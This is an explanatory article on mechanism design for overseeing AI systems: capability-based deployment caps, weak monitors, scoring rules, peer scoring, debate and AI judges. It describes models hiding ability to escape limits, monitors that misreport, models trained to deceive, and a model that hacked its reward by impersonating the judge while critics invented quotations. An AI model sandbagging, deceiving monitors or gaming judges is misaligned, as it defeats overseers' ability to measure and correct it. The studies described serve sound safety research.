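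The human in this model can only set caps, but the cycle condition implies that a reward that depends on the test score would solve the problem in the first case, although the paper doesn't work this out. A cap of 0.8 instead of 0.6 is worth about 0.099 to the strong agent. With a reward of 0.1 for a high score, it would do better to pass the test and accept the cap of 0.6. The weak agent couldn't earn the reward, so the human could use both ideal caps. This requires the human to have something the strong agent values.

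### Policies that tie deployment to test scores

AI companies already publish rules of this kind. Bergemann and colleagues quote 2024 and 2025 versions of the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all set stricter conditions for releasing a model as its measured capabilities rise. The researchers treat such a policy as a mechanism because it publicly commits the company to basing permissions on test scores.

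In the model, test results are honest only if a higher score never leads to tighter limits, whatever the reason for those limits. Companies restrict highly capable models mainly because they could do more damage, whether or not they are more biased, but this still gives a model that wants freedom to act a reason to score low. A company with such a policy therefore can't take a low score as proof of low ability.

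A company can respond by applying the same limits to every model that might be underperforming, as with the common cap in the first case. It can also look for better tests, since any technique that uncovers hidden ability reduces the number of weaker types a strong agent can imitate. Finally, it can respond to high scores with safeguards that the model has no reason to avoid, such as stronger protection against theft of the model, which needn't limit what the model may do for its users.

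The first two responses apply whatever the link between ability and bias, but setting the exact caps requires knowing that link. In the model, the designer knows how biased an agent of each ability is, so a reliable test of ability also reveals the bias. Nobody has measured such a relationship for real systems. If two equally capable agents can have different biases, a test of ability can't show which is more biased.

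### Less bias or less uncertainty

A developer may have to choose between a training method that consistently produces a fairly biased agent and one whose agents are less biased on average but less predictable. Bergemann and colleagues define "interpretability" as how certain the designer is about the agent's bias. They study this choice in the same spending model, except that every agent can now spend any amount and pass as any other.

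Without a cap, the average loss is the average squared bias, which equals the square of the mean bias plus the variance of the bias. Suppose method A always produces a bias of 0.3, while method B produces 0.05 or 0.45 with equal probability. B has the lower mean bias, 0.25, but without a cap it has the higher average loss, 0.1025 against 0.09.

With the best cap for each method, B's loss falls to about 0.050 and A's to 0.054, so B now has the lower loss. The best cap for B, about 0.68, holds back an agent with a bias of 0.45 about 77% of the time, but one with a bias of 0.05 only about 37% of the time. A developer that plans to use a cap can therefore accept more uncertainty in exchange for a lower average bias. In an example from the paper, a developer with no cap would choose a method with a mean bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. With the best cap, it would choose one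 with a mean of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

The best cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, so mean bias and uncertainty about the agent's behaviour affect it in the same way. But reducing either one makes reducing the other more valuable. A lower mean bias loosens the cap, which increases the gain from being sure how the agent will behave, and an agent whose behaviour is more certain makes better use of the freedom that a lower bias allows.

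The model also implies that less uncertainty can sometimes increase the loss. If the mean bias is 0.31 and the standard deviation is already above about 0.22, more variation would make the human slightly better off. This result compares training methods that produce more or less varied agents. It doesn't apply to a tool that reveals a particular agent's bias, because the human can then set the cap to suit that agent. With method B, setting a cap of 0.95 for an agent known to have a bias of 0.05 and 0.55 for one known to have a bias of 0.45 reduces the average loss from 0.050 to 0.042.

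According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents* (2026), mechanism design for AI starts from the premise that people may never understand advanced models well enough to guarantee that the models are aligned. Bergemann and colleagues are less dismissive of attempts to look inside models, which they describe as complementary to their own work. This example suggests that the value of looking inside a model depends on what controls are in place.

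### A weak monitor with a bias of its own

Developers often use a weaker AI model they trust to supervise a stronger one they don't. In the paper's last example, the weak monitor knows how biased the strong agent is, perhaps from reading its written reasoning, but can't do the work itself and doesn't know the right action. The monitor may also be biased. A bias of 0.1 means it prefers the strong agent to overspend by 0.1.

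The human can give the monitor more or less control. It can let the monitor approve the agent or replace it with a fixed action of 0.5, let it choose which actions to permit, or let it set the agent's rewards. Bergemann and colleagues consider a strong agent that has a bias of either 0 or 0.3. With a monitor whose bias is 0.1, their formulas give these results:

| What the monitor controls | Human's loss if the agent has no bias | Human's loss if its bias is 0.3 | Best choice if the chance of a biased agent is |
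|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.09 | below 9% |
| Permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 | 9% to 12% |
| Rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 | above 12% |

A monitor that sets the rewards can get exactly the behaviour that suits its aims, so its bias always harms the human. Giving the monitor this control is worthwhile for the human only if the strong agent is biased often enough. If the monitor's bias were larger, the human would have reason to give it less control.

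The human can do better by limiting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the monitor might report. Each schedule reduces the strong agent's reward by twice the reported bias for every unit the agent spends, which cancels exactly that much bias. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3. If the monitor reports this honestly, the agent spends the right amount. If the monitor reports 0.2 instead, the agent is left with a bias of 0.1, which is what the monitor prefers.

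To deter this lie, every schedule also allows two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8, and prohibits everything else outside the range from 0 to 1. Either extreme earns the agent a bonus of 0.64, the square of the distance from 1 to 1.8, on top of the usual charge or credit. If the agent would like to spend exactly 1 after the charge, the bonus exactly offsets its loss from spending 1.8 instead. If it would like to spend more than 1, it prefers 1.8.

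When the monitor reports honestly, the agent never wants to spend more than 1. But if the monitor reports 0.2 when the right amount is 0.95, the agent wants to spend 1.05. Spending 1 would give it a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025. Spending 1.8 gives it a loss of 0.75² = 0.5625, but the bonus more than makes up for this. The agent therefore takes the extreme action, which leaves both the human and the monitor much worse off.

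The lie gets the monitor the result it prefers nine times in ten and a very bad result the other time. Its average loss is about 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it is honest. The other extreme action, −0.8, also deters it from overstating the bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove that honesty is the monitor's only best choice if the extreme actions are far enough away. The human only needs to know an upper limit on the monitor's bias. An extreme action of 1.8 is enough for any monitor with a bias of up to about 0.18.

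Their proof assumes that the monitor sees the strong agent's bias exactly. An honest monitor that misjudges the bias sets off the extreme actions just as a lying one does. The following losses come from a calculation made for this reference with the paper's reward schedules, and the paper doesn't report them:

| Amount by which the monitor understates the bias | Human's loss with extreme actions at 1.8 and −0.8 | Human's loss without them |
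|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0066 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.009 |

When the error is 0.1, the agent overspends by 0.1 in nine cases out of ten, which adds 0.009 to the loss. In the remaining tenth of cases it spends 1.8, which adds 0.072. The total of 0.081 is almost as bad as the loss of 0.083 from always spending 0.5, so the error cancels nearly all the benefit of using the strong agent.

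Less extreme actions reduce the damage from errors. If the human is sure that the monitor's bias is at most 0.1, an action of 1.56 is extreme enough, and an error of 0.1 then causes a loss of about 0.046. Even so, the bias that the menu guards against would cause a loss of only 0.01 if the monitor could choose the rewards freely. With the extreme action at 1.8 and errors equally likely in either direction, the menu is worthwhile only if the typical error is below about 0.015. The menu therefore suits a monitor that is accurate but can't be trusted. A weak model that supervises a much stronger one seems more likely to be trustworthy but error-prone.

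### Are training rewards payments?

The menu relies on bonuses and charges, which Bergemann and colleagues treat as free for the designer and potentially unlimited. Their examples of scoring agents by one another's reports and of linking agents' rewards rely on the same assumption. In a training run, a bonus or charge is a number that the developer can set to a million at no cost, whereas the provider in the last section had to be paid real money, and limited liability made it expensive to motivate.

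But a payment gives a participant something it already wants, whereas a training reward changes what a model tends to do. AISI points out that economists rarely study participants whose preferences the other side can change in response to their behaviour. A model that knew training could change it in this way might try to avoid that, and a higher reward wouldn't necessarily make up for the change.

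Bergemann and colleagues offer three ways to understand an AI system's preferences. They can be what training has reinforced, a compact description of choices that are stable enough to predict, or a standard that future systems will approach because companies want coherent behaviour and incoherent agents will lose out in markets. Whether current models choose that consistently is an empirical question. The authors add that preferences may depend on the instructions a model receives, so their results may have to be applied to each prompt separately.

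None of these readings fully resolves the objection. If preferences are whatever training has reinforced, a reward given in training becomes part of them, and the model can't simply add it to a separate set of private aims. If preferences describe choices, the designer has to find out whether an announced reward changes those choices. The assumption is easier to defend when the agent has settled aims and cares about some score it will receive later.

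A prohibition enforced by software, such as a block on every payment above a limit, holds whatever the agent wants and however it came to want it. The results on caps and test scores therefore rely less on a theory of AI preferences than the weak monitor's menu does. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* also considers a designer who cannot use payments and has only a formula for scoring the agent's stated confidence and a threshold for approving its actions. The agent in these models must still have a stable wish to act more freely, because otherwise it would have no reason to hide its ability.

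Some people propose offering AI systems real payments instead. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the idea of promising a model money, or computing time for tasks it prefers, in return for something people can verify, such as evidence that it has tampered with a safety test. In the article, the law professor Peter Salib argues that an agent with no way to cooperate has only uncooperative options. Such payments could supply the reward that the strong agent needs to pass its test. But the rewards would no longer be free or unlimited, and the model would have to believe that people would keep their promise. The article also notes that researchers disagree about how coherent AI systems' goals are.

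Rewards can also be tied to the wrong thing. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argues in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026) that companies train models relentlessly on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and benchmark scores. He blames this for cheating, overconfidence and flattery, and recommends simpler measures for narrower uses. His argument is consistent with the paper's grid, in which coarse measurements limit what any reward can achieve. The LessWrong post *alignment as equilibrium design*, about the work of Agarwal and colleagues, raises the harder case of behaviour that nobody can check. Rewards cannot respond to such behaviour, so the model's conduct then depends on how it generalises from its training, or what the post calls its "moral character".

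### Rules fixed in advance

In the model, the agent reports once and acts once under fixed rules. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real agents carry out long sequences of actions, but reply that a whole sequence can count as a single action with a single reward. This is logically sound but hard to use, because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with their length. It also leaves out the case where the designer changes the rules after seeing what the agent has done. Bergemann and colleagues say that case calls for a more serious dynamic theory.

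Knowledge Problem's *what transactive energy already knows*, a published commentary on the paper, addresses that point. It describes testing a model and then deploying it as a slow loop that runs only once. It instead recommends systems that keep comparing results with a target and correcting the difference. Its example is a year-long trial in which devices in more than a hundred households bid for electricity. When demand approached the limit of the local line, the price rose and devices used less. Households on the real-time contract cut their peak demand by 15% to 17% and saved 27% on their bills.

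The trial shows that continuous feedback can enforce a physical limit, but thermostats don't conceal what they can do, and excess demand for electricity is easy to see and reverse. A reader commenting below the commentary objects that a market that reprices every five minutes would act too late if software agents had already leaked data. Feedback can adjust a cap as evidence builds up, but it can't replace a ban on irreversible actions.

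Knowledge Problem also asks who may change the rules when circumstances change. The paper's designer has fixed beliefs and keeps to one mechanism, while an electricity market has an operator with the authority to revise its rules. But an agent may hide its type if the rules can be revised. Suppose the strong agent with a bias of 0.4 is promised a cap of 0.71 whatever its score. If it passes the test, the human learns its type and would prefer to cut the cap to 0.6. An agent that expects this cut will fail the test on purpose.

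The weak monitor's menu depends even more on commitment. Its extreme actions deter lies only if the human would let the agent spend 1.8 after a false report. By then, the human would rather block the payment, and a monitor that expects the human to block it can safely understate the bias.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer keeps its promises, and they cite other research on when people would disclose evidence voluntarily without such promises. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) found in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* that when the designer can't commit, testing helps only if the agent has imperfect recall, for instance because it can't remember whether it has faced the task before.

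In the spending model, whether the human needs to commit in advance depends on how bias varies with ability. When the strong agent is less biased, the ideal caps are 0.6 for a low score and 0.9 for a high one. The human would choose the same caps after seeing the score, so the strong agent can safely reveal its ability even without a promise from the human.

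## Can AI systems be rewarded for telling the truth?

People mostly ask AI systems about the world, such as whether a product launch will succeed or a software update is safe. A system trained on its users' approval may tell them what they want to hear. To prevent this, a designer needs a reward that is highest when the system reports what it believes. Which reward to use depends on whether anyone will ever learn the true answer.

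### Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known

Suppose a firm asks an adviser how likely a launch is to succeed, and the adviser believes the chance is 60%. The firm could pay an amount equal to the probability the adviser gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast would then earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, but a forecast of 100% would earn 0.6, so the adviser does best to exaggerate.

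The quadratic scoring rule, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, removes this incentive. It doubles the probability given to what happened and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. A forecast of 60% scores 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68 if the launch succeeds and 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28 if it fails, an average of 0.52. A forecast of 100% scores 1 if the launch succeeds and −1 if it fails, an average of 0.2.

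In general, an adviser who believes the chance is p and reports q has an expected score of

p² + (1 − p)² − 2(p − q)².

The adviser's report affects only the last term, which is zero if q equals p and lowers the expected score otherwise. The adviser therefore gets the highest expected score by reporting honestly, which makes the rule proper.

The proof assumes that the adviser cares only about its average score. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to obtain experts' judgements, points out that it is hard to find a rule that suits an expert's actual attitude to risk. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens, and a cautious adviser may prefer that to an honest forecast that could score either 0.68 or 0.28.

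Standard scoring rules also assume that the adviser has no stake in what people do with the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) aims to relax this assumption. Suppose the firm will order extra stock if the forecast is at least 70%, and the adviser earns a commission on that stock. If the adviser believes the probability is 60%, reporting 70% lowers its expected score by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so it gains from lying if the commission is above 0.02. If the firm knows the size of the commission, it can deduct that amount from the adviser's pay or make the scores large enough to outweigh it.

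### When the forecast guides the decision

Now suppose the firm must choose between two plans. The adviser believes that plan A would succeed with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.1. The firm will carry out the plan with the better forecast, and it will never learn how the other would have turned out.

If the adviser is honest, the firm chooses A and the adviser expects a score of 0.52. But the adviser could claim that A has only a 5% chance of success while reporting B's 10% honestly. The firm then chooses B, and the adviser expects 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. The lie about A doesn't lower the adviser's score because the firm never tries A. The adviser gains by steering the firm to a plan that will probably fail, because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this problem if the firm always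 picks the plan with the best forecast.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this problem by selling the adviser shares in the project. Suppose a full share pays 1 if the chosen plan succeeds and nothing if it fails. The adviser can buy any fraction of a share, and the price per share at each point equals the fraction it already holds. If it recommends A, a share is worth 0.6 to it, so it buys until the price reaches 0.6. It pays 0.18 in total for a holding worth 0.36 on average, a gain of 0.18. If it recommends B, a share is worth only 0.1 to it, so it buys 0.1 of a share and gains 0.005 on average. The adviser therefore recommends the better plan, and the firm can infer how likely that plan is to succeed from the amount the adviser buys.

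Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, every proper rule for this situation amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares. The firm can therefore reward the adviser only for being right about the plan's expected value. That is enough to work out the chance of success if the plan can only succeed or fail, but when more results are possible, it leaves out things the firm may also want to know, such as how likely the plan is to bankrupt it.

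Suppose one plan earns 50 for certain and another earns 102 or nothing with equal chance, an average of 51. An adviser paid 1% of the earnings expects 0.50 from the first and 0.51 from the second, so it recommends the second. If the firm adds a bonus for accurate forecasts of the result, the first plan becomes more attractive, because an honest forecast gets a quadratic score of 1 when the result is certain and 0.5 when it is a coin toss. If the bonus is more than 0.02 times this score, the adviser recommends the first plan, even though it earns less on average. A smaller bonus would have the same effect if the plans' average earnings were closer.

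The firm also has to give up part of the project's value, and it can't let any adviser bet against the project. If it consults several advisers, it can't pay them according to how much each one changed the firm's beliefs, as a prediction market does. Some advisers will earn money for information that turns out to be useless. Ordinary scoring rules still work for facts that the decision doesn't affect.

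In a comment under Hudson's invitation to the reading group, Oesterheld applies the problem to AI. A system rewarded for accurate predictions has an incentive to make the world more predictable, which isn't what its users want. This can apply even to a system that only answers questions, because people act on its answers.

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and their co-authors proposed a different remedy, in which the firm sometimes tries the plan that looks worse. Suppose the firm carries out the plan with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other plan 1% of the time, then divides the adviser's score by the probability of the plan it tried. The division cancels out that probability, so on average the adviser earns the full score for both forecasts, 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34, whichever plan it makes the firm favour, and it gains nothing by misrepresenting A. This method gets honest forecasts for every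 plan, not just an expected value for one. But the firm must be willing to carry out a plan it believes to be bad, and when it does, the adviser's score is multiplied by 100, to either 98 or −62.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids random choices by using two or more forecasters whose scores add up to zero. With two, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, and the firm chooses the plan with the most optimistic forecast. Suppose both know the facts about A and B. If one claims that A has a 5% chance, the firm still chooses A because the other forecasts 60%, and the liar's score averages −0.605. Neither gains by steering the firm to B, because equally accurate forecasts of B give both a score of zero. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that the firm chooses the best plan in every equilibrium.

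*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats these remedies as interchangeable ways of judging advice against something the advice can't influence. The difficulty is greatest when a forecast changes the event itself, as when a widely believed prediction that a bank will fail causes a run on it. AISI lists what a designer should want to reward in that case as an open question.

### Scoring answers against one another

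Often nobody will observe the truth in time to base a reward on it, if at all. A designer can then use the fact that agents who have looked at the same thing know something about what the others saw.

Bergemann and colleagues work through a two-agent example, which a software update can illustrate. The update is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is safe, neither agent finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one agent finds the fault, and each is equally likely to do so. Each agent controls half of the release and wants to release its half whatever it finds. The company wants both halves released if the update is safe and neither if it is faulty.

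An agent that finds a fault knows for certain that the other found nothing. An agent that finds nothing thinks the other also found nothing with probability 2/3, since that is true in two of the three equally likely cases left. The two possible beliefs are therefore (1, 0) and (2/3, 1/3), where the first number is the probability that the other found nothing. The company treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and applies the quadratic rule to the belief that goes with it:

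| Agent's report | Score if the other reports no fault | Score if the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found no fault has an expected reward of 5/9 if it says so and 1/3 if it invents one. An agent that found a fault has an expected reward of 1 if it reports the fault and 7/9 if it hides it. Honesty raises the expected reward by 2/9 in both cases, even though the company never checks the update itself.

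The agents' wish to release the update could still outweigh these scores. If a release were worth 1 to an agent, hiding a fault would gain it 1 but lower its score by 2/9. The company could multiply all the scores by at least 4.5, or it could cancel the benefit of releasing by subtracting 1 from the reward of any agent that releases its half. Bergemann and colleagues use the subtraction, and they also prohibit any action that doesn't match the two reports.

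They prove a general theorem for two or more agents. If each type an agent might have goes with a different belief about the other agents, the designer can bring about any behaviour the agents can carry out. A false report lowers an agent's expected score by the squared distance between its actual belief and the belief its report implies, multiplied by a number the designer chooses. In the example, the squared distance is (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/9. The designer needs to choose a number large enough that this loss outweighs the most any agent could gain from lying.

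The idea goes back to a 1988 theorem about auctions by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean. When bidders' values are related, each bidder can infer something from its own value about what the others will bid. The seller can therefore add side bets on the other bids, designed so that honest bidders break even and liars lose. This lets the seller make bidders reveal their values while still keeping all the profit for itself. Real bidders, however, may be unable to pay the losses such bets require, or unwilling to risk them. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that AI rewards are free and unlimited, an assumption with the difficulties described in the last section.

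The rewards may have to be very large. If two types hold the beliefs (0.67, 0.33) and (0.66, 0.34), the squared distance between them is 0.0002, and the designer must multiply the scores by 5,000 to deter a lie worth 1. If their beliefs are identical, no multiple is enough. This is a serious limit when the designer wants agents to reveal their aims, because knowing its own aims may not help an agent predict what the others know or want. The designer also has to know what each type believes about the rest, and Wilson doubted that any real auctioneer had this kind of knowledge.

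### When everyone gives the same empty answer

The table of scores allows another equilibrium. Suppose one agent always reports a fault and the other never does, whatever they find. The first scores 1 and would get 7/9 if it changed its report. The second scores 1/9 and would get −1 if it changed. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though the reports contain no information and the update never goes out. The first agent also scores more this way than if both were honest, when it would average 2/3.

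The raters described earlier, who earned 1 each for agreeing, could earn that every time by always picking the answer on the left. One remedy is to subtract from their reward the rate at which their answers match on *different* questions. Careful raters might agree 80% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones, for an average reward of 0.3. Raters who always pick the left answer agree 100% of the time on both, so their average reward is 0.

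The Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If everybody gives the same empty answer and expects everybody else to do so, that answer is no more common than predicted, so it earns nothing.

These remedies make empty answers less profitable but don't rule them out. Under the first remedy, a rater who starts reading while the other rater keeps picking the left answer still gets nothing and has to do the extra work of reading, so participants have to switch to honest answers together. Questions with known answers would give each participant a reason to switch alone, but only if the company can find them.

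*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts this line of work to language models. Each model in turn acts as the source, and another as the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. A source answer that doubles the probability scores about 0.69, and one that halves it scores about −0.69.

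The method relies on informed answers being better than uninformed ones at predicting other answers. A student who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but one who can't is little help in predicting the right solution. If all the models and the expert share beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. An empty answer that the expert already expects doesn't change the expert's estimate, so its reward is zero. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honesty remains approximately best when beliefs differ, provided there are enough models and experts and both groups come from the same varied population.

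A real expert may not know which answers the models have all come to give. Suppose the models all start using an odd stock phrase that the expert expects in only one answer in a thousand. After seeing one model use it, the expert might put the chance that another uses it at 50%, and every model would earn about 6.2. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the expert knows how the models behave, but a small language model serving as the expert with no further training may not know this.

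### What happened when researchers tried peer scoring

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, using 50,000 false answers. They then tried to reverse this training without telling the model which answers were correct. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The only expert was SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training with rewards from an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But three of the four copies were honest, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when most answers are false.

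Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to tell honest models from deceptive ones. An ordinary judge did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer scoring still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. They explain that a misleading source does more harm to a weak expert's predictions, because a weak expert has to rely on the source while a strong one can work out most of the answer itself. They found the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF, without being instructed to.

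The advantage depends on the expert being weak. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24, so a developer with a strong judge it can trust should probably use the judge. Results also varied across the 36 combinations of expert and participant. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, and the best result came from an expert larger than the participants.

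The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ more outside science. If so, peer scoring would be least reliable on contested questions where nobody can check the answer.

When at least two of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive ones higher than the honest ones. A much smaller expert still mostly scored the honest ones higher, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorems cover a single model that lies on its own, not a group that lies together.

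Bergemann and colleagues think their theorem shows something similar. They assume the designer already knows what each type believes, whereas Qiu and colleagues have the expert model estimate how one answer bears on another. These estimates make Qiu and colleagues' method usable, but its guarantees depend on how good the estimates are.

### Two agents with opposite biases

A designer can also reward agents according to how their actions compare. Bergemann and colleagues return to the spending problem from the last section, but with two agents that each make their own decision and have their own bias. The human doesn't know either bias but knows how the two are related.

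If the two agents' biases are always equal and opposite, the paper's reward reduces to a penalty for disagreement. For example, suppose one agent wants to overspend by 0.3 and the other wants to underspend by 0.3. If the penalty is 4.5 times the square of the difference between the amounts they spend, one overspends by only 0.03 and the other underspends by the same amount. The loss from each agent falls from 0.09 to 0.0009, and a larger penalty reduces it further.

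The fine works only because the agents' biases cancel out. If they were 0.3 and −0.1, the same fine would leave the agents overspending by 0.12 and 0.08, and a heavier fine would move both amounts towards 0.1. If both biases were 0.3, the agents would never disagree and the fine would change nothing.

Bergemann and colleagues can also handle other relations between the biases, as long as the relation is known. If the second bias is always minus one third of the first, a difference of 0.4 between them must mean 0.3 and −0.1. Under the paper's reward schedule, the agents' spending differs by a small, fixed fraction of the difference in their biases. The schedule can therefore offset each bias as if the human had observed it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works whenever one agent's bias falls as the other's rises and both are zero together. The outcome is also the only equilibrium,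 so the agents can't settle on an empty answer as they can with peer scoring.

It isn't clear how a designer would learn such a relation. Two models trained by the same company on similar data could easily share a bias, in which case their agreement would be no evidence that they were right. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may follow no such curve, and leave open how best to link rewards in that case.

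### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed setting two AI systems against each other in front of a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements about a question, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues hope that defending a lie is harder than refuting one.

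Suppose a debater claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 5,000, and the judge has time to look up only one of them. The opponent says the total is wrong. The first debater must then say what each half adds up to, and if the total is false, at least one of these figures is false too. The opponent picks a half with a false figure, and they repeat the process. After ten rounds only one number remains, and the judge looks it up.

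Irving and colleagues express this advantage in terms of computational complexity. A judge who hears one argument can settle questions in the class NP, where a short proof is enough to establish a yes. If both sides play perfectly, debate lets the same judge settle any question in PSPACE, which researchers believe is a much larger class. It includes working out who can force a win in many board games. In an early experiment, debaters revealed a few pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to try to convince a simple image classifier which digit it was. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

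Playing a debate perfectly may take an impossible amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the number of steps the honest side needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially more.

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a further problem, obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may split its case into 1,000 steps, one of them false, so that neither side can find the false one. The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't identify the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the opponent instead estimates how likely each step is to be true, and the first debater has to show that an estimate is wrong. The first debater can't do this if it doesn't know which step is false either. The opponent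 can then safely put each step at 99.9%, which leaves only about a 37% chance that all 1,000 are true.

A correct argument with 1,000 equally fragile steps would do no better. The protocol therefore needs honest debaters to find arguments whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates, a condition known as stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues this work by relating stability to an established measure of how sensitive a calculation is to changes in its inputs.

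### Training a model through debate

All these theorems assume that the judge can at least decide the last small question correctly. In practice, developers increasingly use AI judges, and a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate prevents this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters.

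They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which saw the solution and tried to convince the judge that it was wrong. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answers and didn't learn during the experiment.

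| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to write comments impersonating the judge, which appeared in nearly all its solutions by 60% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's reliability and the model's accuracy held up much longer. This matters because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, so slower learning may account for some of the delay in the decline, though it doesn't obviously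 explain the higher peak.

In two further tests, the rewards overrode the models' instructions. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to attack every solution, but both groups learned the same adversarial style. When told to give wrong answers, the model learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, with or without a critic.

But the critic was rewarded for winning, whether or not it told the truth. When a solution was correct, the critic could gain only by misleading the judge, and it learned to quibble over the wording of problems. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations. Giving the solution's author a second turn made up for much of the judge's weakness, although the author also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at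 length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words, although such a short limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think the players will probably manipulate the judge unless something restrains them.

They also trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It learned to recognise bad solutions well, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. Debate requires both knowing the truth and convincing a weaker judge of it, and these appear to be separate skills.

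A similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026 was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the other team's easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training. Both teams used mathematics, where flaws in an argument are relatively easy to find. It may be much harder for an AI judge to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one on questions of judgement.

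## What changes when AI agents bid and trade for people?

An agent that bids or bargains for a user enters a market whose rules somebody else has set, and the user first has to tell it what they want. Delegation therefore adds a second game, in which users choose what to tell their agents before the agents play against one another. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, call the users' game the meta-game. Whether a user can gain by deceiving their own agent depends on how the agents learn and on the auction they take part in.

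### When it pays to mislead your own agent

An agent's *regret* is the difference between what it earned and what the best constant bid would have earned. If an agent earned 300 over 1,000 auctions and the best constant bid, 7, would have earned 350, its regret is 50, or 0.05 per auction. A regret-minimising agent learns to bid so that its regret per auction approaches zero as the auctions continue. Data from large advertising markets mostly fit this kind of learning.

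Kolumbus and Nisan mostly study a standard algorithm called multiplicative weights. The agent starts with equal weights on all bids up to the value its user reported. After each auction it works out what every possible bid would have earned, and shifts weight towards the better ones. It then draws its next bid at random in proportion to the weights.

Suppose A and B use such agents in a long series of second-price auctions for identical items. A reports a value of 1 and B reports 0.5. A's agent soon learns that any bid above 0.5 wins, and it stops bidding lower. B's agent then loses every auction. None of its possible bids would have earned anything, so its weights stop changing and it keeps bidding at random between 0 and 0.5. These losing bids set the price, so A pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

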